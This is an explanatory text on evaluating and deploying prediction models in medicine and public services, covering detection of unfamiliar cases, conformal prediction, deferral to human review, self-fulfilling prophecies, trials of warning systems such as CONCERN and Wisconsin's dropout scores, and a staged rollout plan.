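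A distance check can wrongly flag a case because of an unusual value in an input that hardly affects the outcome. It also cannot detect a difference that nobody recorded, such as a rare gene in a patient who otherwise looks typical.

*Density estimates* are more flexible. They measure how common cases like the new one are in the training data, even if the data form several clusters. But they can fail badly with images. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues trained several density models on photographs of animals and vehicles, and the models gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on.

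Another option is to train several models and treat wide disagreement between their predictions as a warning. This would have helped with the retinal photographs, where models that agreed on images from familiar cameras disagreed on images from a new one. Agreement is weaker evidence that a prediction is reliable, because models trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

### Why a model can be confident far from its data

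A model's own confidence is a poor substitute for these checks. Suppose a model fitted to tumours of 10–50 mm calculates the log odds of malignancy as (size in mm − 30)/5. It predicts a 50% risk at 30 mm and 88% at 40 mm. If someone enters 300 mm by mistake, the log odds are 54 and the predicted risk is practically 100%. The log odds continue in a straight line beyond the training data, so predictions become more confident as the entered size moves further outside that range.

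Many neural networks have the same weakness, because their outputs also follow straight lines far from the training data. A further problem with networks that sort images into categories is that their probabilities must add up to 100% across the categories they know, even if an image belongs to none of them.

Researchers have developed better detectors, but these work best on the easiest cases. OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark from 2023, tested how well detectors separate photographs of familiar categories from photographs of new ones. For a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories, using the network's own confidence as the detector gave an AUC of 0.76 when the new categories resembled the familiar ones and 0.85 when they were very different. A method called ASH, which discards the weaker signals inside the network, raised the AUC to 0.96 for the very different categories but only to 0.78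 for the similar ones. In medicine, the difficult cases may matter most, since a model is more likely to receive scans from a slightly different scanner than images unrelated to medicine.

A high detection score also does not show that a detector will improve decisions. Schneider and colleagues' proof about calibration error applies to common scores for detecting errors, so a hospital comparing detectors should use its own error costs.

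### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* adds a margin of error to any model's predictions and guarantees how often the resulting range will contain the true value. For example, a hospital could use it to turn a model's predictions of how many days patients will stay into ranges that are right at least 90% of the time.

1. Set aside 99 patients whom the developers did not use for training.
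2. For each of them, calculate the absolute error, the gap between the predicted and actual stay.
3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, which might be 3 days.
4. Give each new patient a range of 3 days either side of the prediction. If the model predicts 5 days, the range is 2 to 8.

The guarantee follows from ranking the new patient's error with the other 99. If the new patient resembles the others, so that any order of the 100 errors is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 90/100 chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the range contains the true stay.

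In general, with *n* patients set aside and a permitted error rate of *α*, the hospital takes the *k*th smallest error, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) rounded up. The probability of success is at least *k*/(*n* + 1), which is never below 1 − *α*. This holds even if the model is inaccurate, although a bad model produces wide ranges.

However, the guarantee holds only on average over all patients. If 90% of patients are otherwise healthy and 10% are frail, the ranges could be right for 95% of the healthy patients and only 45% of the frail ones, and still be right for 90% overall (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45%). The hospital can calculate a separate margin for each group, but it has to identify the groups beforehand and have enough patients in each. The guarantee also does not apply to patients selected afterwards, such as those with an alarming prediction.

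It also assumes that new patients resemble the old ones, which is doubtful when conditions change. If every error doubles at another hospital, a margin of 3 days covers only errors that would have been under 1.5 days at the first hospital. If 60% of the first hospital's errors were that small, the "90%" ranges would be right only 60% of the time at the new one, and the calculation would not show the drop.

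The same ranking method can set the cut-off for a distance check. If a hospital flags patients who are further from the training data than the 95th closest of 99 ordinary patients, it will flag about 5% of ordinary patients on average. This controls false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the check will catch unusual patients.

### When to hand a case to a person

*Deferral* means passing a case to a person or another procedure. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the cost of review as well as the costs of errors. Without a review, the hospital would choose whichever of acting and holding back has the smaller expected cost, as in the threshold formula. If a review costs *r* and always leads to the right decision, the hospital should defer when

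min[(1 − *p*) × *cFP*, *p* × *cFN*] > *r*.

Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to an unnecessary treatment, 19 to a missed case and 0.3 to a review. The treatment threshold is then 5%. Under the rule, a case goes to review when its risk is between 1.6% (0.3/19) and 70% (1 − 0.3).

Real reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they miss 10% of the people who need treatment and treat 20% of those who don't. The expected cost of a review becomes

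0.3 + *p* × 0.1 × 19 + (1 − *p*) × 0.2 × 1 = 0.5 + 1.7*p*.

| Predicted risk | Treat | Send home | Perfect review | Realistic review | Best real option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.52 | Send home |
| 4% | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.57 | Review |
| 20% | 0.80 | 3.80 | 0.30 | 0.84 | Treat |
| 80% | 0.20 | 15.20 | 0.30 | 1.86 | Treat |

Allowing for reviewers' mistakes narrows the range for review to risks between 2.9% and 18.5%. At a risk of 20%, a perfect reviewer would be worth consulting, but a real one would miss too many people who need treatment. If the hospital cannot review everyone in the range, it should start with the patients for whom a review saves most.

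The rule depends on *p* being right. The patient with the mistyped tumour size has a predicted risk of nearly 100%, so the rule would not send that patient for review. The hospital therefore needs to check whether a case resembles the training data before it applies the rule. If the hospital can only estimate a range for *p*, it can defer the cases where the best action changes within that range.

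### Deciding which donor kidneys to defer

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) applied this last idea to donated kidneys in the United States. In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors were never transplanted. Organisations offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, and it can deteriorate before anyone accepts it. They can speed up the process by offering the kidney out of sequence, but this passes over patients with higher priority.

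The researchers predicted whether someone would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. They set the cost of keeping a hard-to-place kidney in sequence at 1 and the cost of needlessly moving a kidney out of sequence at 0.5. With these costs, a kidney should stay in sequence if its chance of early acceptance is at least 1/(1 + 0.5), or two-thirds.

One set of readable rules came from a decision tree and another from a random forest. Each rule had a 99% confidence interval for the acceptance rate of the kidneys it covered, and the program used the rule only if that interval was entirely above or entirely below two-thirds. For example, the interval for kidneys with good overall quality scores but some scarring ran from 49% to 71%, so the program did not use that rule.

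The rules classified 93.5% of the 21,574 test kidneys. XGBoost, the more complex model, classified the other 6.5% in place of human reviewers. The table shows how accurately each method predicted early acceptance.

| Result from the rules | Kidneys | Accuracy, rules | Accuracy, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets chose the same action | 17,121 | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Only the tree's rules settled it | 1,689 | 56.5% | 65.8% |
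| Only the forest's rules settled it | 1,371 | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Neither settled it, or they conflicted | 1,393 | – | 70.4% |

When both sets of rules agreed, using readable rules reduced accuracy very little. However, XGBoost was less accurate on kidneys that only one set of rules had settled than on those the program deferred, so the program did not defer the hardest cases.

One reason may be that a narrow interval shows only that researchers know a group's average well. Individual kidneys in the group can still be hard to predict. One of the tree's rules moves kidneys out of sequence because the interval for early acceptance among similar kidneys is 50–66%. If the true rate is 58%, the expected cost of that action is 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.29. A reliable review with a cost of 0.1 would be worthwhile, but the program does not defer these kidneys because the whole interval is below two-thirds.

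The data also limit where the results apply. The researchers excluded donors whose records showed out-of-sequence or expedited offers, which probably removed many of the kidneys that were hardest to place. The test kidneys came from the same years as the training kidneys, so the test does not show how the rules would perform in later years. The rule with the 50–66% interval applies only to kidneys recovered up to 2019, so it cannot be used for new ones.

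Pollack and colleagues caution that low error on historical data is not enough to justify a recommendation. The records show which kidneys surgeons accepted, not which they should have accepted. Of the 2,738 discarded kidneys in the test data with reasonably good quality scores, the program would have flagged 1,920 for faster placement, but nobody knows how many of those would have been transplanted.

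To look for outdated practices, the researchers asked an AI agent based on GPT-6 to compare 113 rules with medical research. It recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of the eight concerned donors with sudden kidney injury. Surgeons have often refused these donors' kidneys, but recent studies suggest that they can last as long as others after transplant. A model that accurately predicted the refusals would score well on the historical data while labelling usable kidneys as hard to place. The researchers regard the audit as a proof of concept and want clinicians to examine its findings.

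## Testing whether using the model improves outcomes

A model can predict the right outcome, respect every constraint and pass unfamiliar cases to a person, and still help no one. A prediction helps only if it leads someone to take an action that works and that they would not have taken anyway. Test data cannot show whether this happens, because they describe decisions that people made without the model.

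### Why a correct prediction may change nothing

Suppose 200 of a hospital's 10,000 patients die each year after a sudden deterioration, and a new model sends alerts about patients at high risk.

1. The model flags 120 of the 200 in time.
2. Staff were already worried about 80 of them, so the alert is news for only 40.
3. Staff respond to half of those 40 alerts. They dismiss some because so many alerts are false, and for others they have no free bed or nurse.
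4. Treatment saves one in five of the 20 patients they reach, or 4 people.

The model identifies 60% of the deaths in advance and prevents 2%. A better model that flagged 140 of the 200 would save less than one more person if the other proportions stayed the same. Responding to all 40 new alerts from the current model would save four more. Even a perfect model would save nobody if no treatment worked.

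*Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* suggests that some models fail to improve care because they are no better than clinicians' own judgement. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites an argument that building a social goal into a prediction can backfire, because staff who don't share the goal may ignore the prediction.

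Another problem is that the people at highest risk may not be those who would benefit most from help. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a student who is likely to leave school because of a planned move to another city. Suppose a school has 100 tutoring places and three groups of 100 students.

| Main reason for the risk | Drop out without tutoring | Drop out with tutoring | Dropouts prevented |
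|---|---|---|---|
| Planning to move away | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| Failing several subjects | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Slightly behind | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Ranking by risk gives every place to the first group and prevents 2 dropouts, while ranking by benefit gives the places to the second group and prevents 20. Even tutoring the students at lowest risk would prevent more dropouts than following the risk ranking.

To rank students by benefit, the school needs to estimate each one's risk with and without tutoring, but its records show only one of those outcomes for each student. Ranking by risk is a good substitute when help reduces everyone's risk by the same proportion. For example, if a drug cuts every patient's risk by a quarter, a 40% risk falls by 10 percentage points and an 8% risk falls by 2.

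### When withholding treatment makes a prediction come true

Using a model can also make outcomes worse while its measured performance improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects, so it decides to treat only those with a good chance of surviving six months. A model trained on past patients correctly predicts shorter survival for those with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds it from the patients who would benefit.

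Suppose there are 1,000 patients with fast-growing tumours and 1,000 with slow-growing ones, and the centre used to give them all radiotherapy. Radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours. For those with slow-growing tumours, survival is 70% with or without it.

| Policy | Survival, fast-growing | Survival, slow-growing | Deaths within six months | AUC |
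|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 40% | 70% | 900 | 0.65 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 20% | 70% | 1,100 | 0.75 |

The model's AUC rises because the patients with poor predicted outcomes now do even worse. Someone who monitored only the AUC would call the model a success, although 200 more people have died. The centre could have halved its use of radiotherapy and avoided these deaths by treating only the fast-growing tumours.

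With the same figures, a helpful model can also appear to fail. If the centre had previously treated nobody and then used the model to find and treat fast-growing tumours, deaths would fall from 1,100 to 900, but the AUC would also fall, from 0.75 to 0.65. A manager who withdrew the model because of its lower AUC would end a policy that had prevented 200 deaths.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting in which one yes-or-no feature divides the patients, the old policy treated everyone or no one, the new policy treats only one group, and the mix of patients stays the same. In this setting, one can tell whether the model did harm if one knows the old policy, which risk group the new policy treats, and whether the AUC rose or fell. In real hospitals, past treatment varied and the mix of patients changes, so the AUC can also rise or fall for other reasons. Harm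 is still a realistic danger, because doctors use some prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients who are likely to do badly. Whether that harms these patients depends on how much the treatment would have helped them.

Checking calibration would reveal the problem in this example, because the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours but only 20% of those patients now survive. A team that mistook this gap for ordinary drift might retrain the model on the new records. The retrained model would correctly predict 20%, and doctors would keep withholding the treatment.

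Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated on past data stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every group, treatment stays the same or has no effect on the outcome. Deploying a model that stays calibrated has therefore not changed the outcome it predicts. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which is slightly too strong. If the centre stopped treating slow-growing tumours and changed nothing else, survival would stay at 40% and 70% and the model would remain calibrated, but 1,000 people would avoid the side effects of a treatment that did not help them.

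### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012 Wisconsin's education department began giving schools a risk score for every pupil in the middle grades, based on more than 40 facts about the pupil, school and district. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used nearly a decade of records to examine whether the scores helped.

The scores ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80 among about 215,000 pupils scored in eighth grade. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. However, the scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, especially for White pupils. Among pupils whose actual graduation rate was 80%, the predicted chance was around 35% for White pupils and 60% for others, so a school that helped pupils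 in order of predicted risk would have reached these White pupils first.

The researchers estimated the labels' effect with a *regression discontinuity*, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. Pupils just either side of the high-risk cut-off had almost identical scores, but only those on one side got the high-risk label and priority for help. If the label led to effective help, the graduation rate should jump at the cut-off.

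| Change of label | Pupils near the cut-off | Change in graduation rate, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 |

An increase of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the interval includes no effect and a small harm. The method measures the effect only for pupils near the cut-off, who are not the ones at greatest risk. It also cannot detect a benefit or harm that the system brought to everyone, for example if counsellors took time away from other pupils.

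The system ran until 2023. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that schools had no prescriptive guidance on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what the schools did. Without such records, researchers cannot tell whether schools failed to act or took actions that didn't work.

Randomised trials of similar systems have also had modest results. Perdomo and colleagues describe one from 2014 with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils. After a year, schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence, but researchers found no effect on suspensions or low grades. A later trial in 41 schools had similar results after two years.

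Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin did not need individual scores to direct help. Five schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts, and facts about schools and districts predict dropout almost as well as the full model. Offering help throughout the worst-affected schools would therefore do as much good as targeting individuals, provided the help works equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate. This assumption would fail for the pupils in the tutoring example. The researchers also warn against applying the result to places with a very different social geography, such as New York City.

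### Trials of clinical prediction tools

Medical researchers publish far more prediction models than trials of the models' effects. *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models* reports that a PubMed search for such models found 1,918 articles from 2002 and 26,326 from 2022. It also cites several reviews that found a lack of evidence that decision tools based on these models improve outcomes in acute care.

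Trials can show whether a model fails to improve treatment, or changes treatment without improving outcomes. *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* summarises two trials of the GRACE score, which estimates risk in patients with suspected heart attacks and related conditions. In AGRIS, with 2,318 patients, using the score led to more invasive treatment but no better outcomes after a year. In UKGRIS, with 3,050 patients, it improved neither treatment nor outcomes. COACH, a trial of 5,452 emergency patients with heart failure, did show a benefit. Its protocol linked each risk level to an action, with early discharge for low-risk patients and admission for high-risk patients.

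One of the best recent results comes from CONCERN, an early warning system for hospital wards. It analyses when and how often nurses check on a patient, because they check more often when they are worried. The system turns these patterns into hourly risk scores for the whole care team, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. In a trial that randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use the system or continue as usual, 0.55% of patients died in hospital with it and 0.95% without it, or one death prevented for every 250 patients, as NEJM Journal Watch reports. Peter Liu's summary for JournalFeed gives an adjusted hazard ratio of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78), meaning a 36% lower risk of death at any given time.

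CONCERN relies on signs that staff already suspect a problem, a kind of cue that a reviewer might reject in other models. An X-ray model that detects heart-monitor leads gives no new information to the doctor who ordered the monitoring. But the rest of the team may not know that a nurse is worried, so this kind of cue may be useful in CONCERN. The trial provides better evidence of this than inspecting the inputs could.

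*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) describes another successful trial, which included 39 physicians and 15,965 hospital patients and met its primary outcome. A model analysed each patient's electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and warned the physician if it predicted a high risk of death.

Other trials leave more doubt. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined randomised trials of several kinds of monitoring. Compared with standard care, alerts from predictive models had an odds ratio for death of 1.22, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 2.31. This range includes both a large reduction in the odds of death and a doubling of them. The estimate does not include CONCERN, since the six trials in the mortality analysis had 13,716 observations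 in total and CONCERN alone had 60,893 hospital stays. Yin and colleagues rate their confidence in the estimate as very low.

Small benefits are also hard to detect. In the hospital at the start of this section, the model reduced deaths from 200 to 196 per 10,000 patients. A trial would need about 1.9 million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The reduction in CONCERN was ten times as large, at 40 deaths per 10,000. A tool may therefore be useful even if its trial is inconclusive, but the hospital would still lack evidence that it is worth its cost.

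### When better prediction is worth buying

An organisation that wants better outcomes can improve its model, pay for more places or staff, or measure something more useful. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) compares predicting an outcome with measuring its causes. In an example adapted from the paper, students return to college for a second year only if they have time to study and have mastered the prerequisites. Financial aid solves a lack of time and tutoring solves a lack of prerequisites, but the college can offer each student only one. Of 1,600 students, 900 have neither problem, 300 lack only time, 300 lack only the prerequisites and 100 lack both.

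A perfect forecast shows which 700 students will leave, but not why. If the college tutors all of them, 300 stay. A test of the prerequisites predicts who will leave with only 81% accuracy, but it shows who needs tutoring. The college can keep the same 300 by tutoring only the 400 who fail the test. If aid is cheap enough, the college can also give it to everyone who passes and keep another 300.

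The table gives the value of the best policy in each case, minus the cost of help. One unit is the value of keeping one student.

| Cost of helping one student | Perfect forecast | Prerequisites test | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 230 | 440 | 530 |
| 0.3 | 90 | 180 | 390 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 | 250 |

Liu and colleagues prove that, in models of this type, a forecast of the outcome is guaranteed to be the most useful single measurement only if one action would secure a good outcome for everyone. The proof assumes that all the variables are yes-or-no and that the college knows how they determine the outcome. It also leaves out the cost of measuring, and a forecast from existing records may be much cheaper than testing 1,600 students. As the last column shows, a forecast can still be valuable alongside a test. The college could use it to choose whom to test.

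Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare better prediction with more capacity. They consider an agency that can interview a limited number of people and wants to reach as many as possible of those who will fare worst. Their *prediction-access ratio* divides the gain from a small increase in capacity by the gain from a small improvement in prediction. The agency should expand capacity when

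cost of more capacity / cost of better prediction < prediction-access ratio.

They measure prediction by *R²*, the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains. Suppose an employment office can interview 1,500 of 10,000 jobseekers, wants to reach the 1,500 who will be unemployed the longest, and has a model with an R² of 0.15. If outcomes and errors follow bell-shaped distributions, their formula gives roughly these results.

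| Option | Interviews | R² | Worst-off people reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 1,500 | 0.15 | 480 (32%) |
| Better model | 1,500 | 0.25 | 575 (38%) |
| More interviews | 2,500 | 0.15 | 705 (47%) |

The extra interviews reach about 2.3 times as many additional people as the better model, so they are worth choosing if they cost less than about 2.3 times as much. If 1,000 interviews cost €50,000 and the better model costs €30,000, the interviews cost 1.7 times as much, and the office should pay for them. If the better model costs €15,000, the interviews cost 3.3 times as much, and the office should buy the model.

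For an office with no model, by contrast, choosing 1,500 people at random reaches 15% of the worst-off. A model with an R² of 0.10 would raise this to 28%, whereas 1,000 more random interviews would raise it only to 25%. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues conclude that better prediction is most valuable when an agency can predict almost nothing or when its system is already nearly perfect.

They also tested the idea on German employment records covering 274,515 jobseekers, using a model with an R² of 0.15. Interviewing the 10% with the longest predicted unemployment reached 28% of those who remained unemployed for more than a year, and interviewing 25% reached 56%. A small decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper reached 1–8% fewer. An office that used the tree could make up for this with some extra interviews, and its caseworkers would have a rule they can understand.

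These calculations measure how many people an agency finds, not how many it helps. They also assume that an unnecessary interview does no harm, which is reasonable for an offer of job counselling but not for a child-welfare investigation.

### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang and colleagues argue more broadly against using predictions to decide what happens to people. They define *predictive optimisation* as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and making decisions about them based on those predictions. The definition covers a college that admits applicants according to their predicted grades, but not one that applies a fixed test-score rule or trains a model to copy its admissions officers.

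From 387 reports, articles and web pages, the researchers found 47 likely examples and chose eight with serious consequences. They were tools for pretrial risk (COMPAS), child maltreatment (AFST), job performance (HireVue), school dropout (EAB Navigate), credit (Upstart), suicide (Facebook), medical risk (Optum ImpactPro) and life insurance (Velogica). The researchers describe seven recurring shortcomings:

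- Good predictions may not lead to good decisions. For example, setting a higher bail amount can itself make reoffending more likely.
- The target may not match the goal, as when arrests stand in for crimes.
- The training data may not resemble the cases in use. Some US courts use a pretrial tool in places where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict. A linear model with two inputs was about as accurate as COMPAS, which had access to 137.
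- When groups have different base rates, a calibrated tool cannot give them equal false positive rates, so technical adjustments cannot remove every disparity.
- People cannot easily challenge a decision they don't understand, and a proper appeals process uses up much of the money that automation saves.
- People adapt to the measure. One reason for the rejection of a proposed US kidney-allocation score was that it gave patients less incentive to look after their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed younger would have been more likely to get a transplant.

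Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence of every shortcoming in all eight tools. They conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers and the organisations using them should have to justify them before deployment. At present, critics usually have to prove harm afterwards. The researchers offer 27 questions for developers to answer. They expect less justification for minor decisions, such as whom to show a travel advertisement, than for decisions that seriously burden people who cannot go elsewhere.

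The evidence is less uniform than this summary suggests. Much of it is partial, for example because it comes from a similar tool or from the researchers' own analysis. The researchers selected the eight tools for their importance and public documentation, so the results don't show how common these problems are in other tools.

The best reply is that any decision procedure has many of the same faults, so the fair comparison is with the people or rules that would otherwise decide. Demanding proof only from the new system could keep a worse one in place. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased, and that agencies rarely test whether their rules achieve their goals. The bail study's simulations suggest that an algorithm could reduce crime without increasing detention, and deaths on the UK liver waiting list fell after a score replaced transplant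 centres' own choice of recipients.

Wang and colleagues accept part of this reply. They say a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harm. But they point out that an agency has more options than a complex model or a fallible official. It could use a short formula, a simple priority rule or a lottery among qualified applicants, or it could make the resource less scarce.

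To tell whether a model would improve outcomes in a particular case, an agency needs to compare it with current practice and a simple rule on similar people. The comparison should cover what happened to people afterwards, which groups suffered the errors and how many errors the agency later corrected. Suppose a benefits office's staff wrongly refuse 400 people a year and a model would wrongly refuse 350. If a quarter of the people wrongly refused by staff win an appeal, 300 still go without money they are owed. If only one in twenty of those wrongly refused by the model win an appeal, about 333 go without, even though the model makes fewer mistakes.

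It is reasonable to expect the organisation that wants to use the model to justify using it, because that organisation has the data and controls the rollout. But it should have to show only that the model is better than the available alternatives, not that the model is free of faults.

### A sequence for introducing a model

1. **Run the model silently.** The hospital calculates predictions for real patients without showing them to staff. It checks whether inputs arrive in time, how many alerts each nurse would receive and how many concern patients whom staff are already treating. It should also record treatments and outcomes, because these are the last data that the model has not influenced. Silent running cannot show whether alerts would help.

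2. **Test the model in a trial that measures outcomes.** Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a *cluster-randomised trial*, in which some randomly chosen caregivers have access to the model and others don't. Randomising individual patients would work less well, since a doctor who learns from one patient's alert may treat the next patient differently.

Patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so a cluster trial needs more patients than a trial that randomises them individually. If outcomes have a correlation of 0.001 within wards of 1,000 patients, the required number is multiplied by 1 + 999 × 0.001, or about 2. A hospital group that eventually wants the model on every ward can use a *stepped-wedge* trial, in which wards start using it at different, randomly chosen times. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim,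 Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for such a trial at several hospitals.

The trial should record what staff do as well as what happens to patients. AGRIS and UKGRIS both found no benefit, but their treatment data point to different problems. If a trial is impossible, comparing people on either side of a cut-off is usually more convincing than comparing outcomes before and after the launch, because other things may have changed over the same period.

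3. **Monitor the model in a way that allows for its own effects.** Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 30% now die at a rate of 15%. The model may be overestimating risk, or its alerts may be saving half of these patients. Care may also have improved for other reasons, which Magouliotis and colleagues describe as a common cause of outdated risk scores in heart surgery. To tell these explanations apart, the hospital can keep a few randomly chosen wards without alerts for as long as the benefit remains uncertain. If similar patients on those wards die at a rate of 30%, the predictions are right and the alerts are helping.

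Retraining the model on the 15% figure would lead it to classify these patients as low-risk, the same mistake as the asthma rule in the pneumonia study. The hospital should retrain on data from the wards without alerts or correct for treatment. It should also track treatment and outcomes in each important group of patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that monitoring guidance from American and European regulators concentrates on predictive performance, a focus that would miss the harm in the radiotherapy example.

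4. **Set the conditions for withdrawal before launch.** The hospital might decide to stop if deaths rise in any major group, if staff are treating patients no differently after six months, or if the trial rules out a benefit large enough to justify the cost. A fall in AUC should lead to an investigation, not automatic withdrawal, because it may be a sign that the model is working. One named person needs the authority to switch the model off, and staff need enough practice without it to take over the same day.
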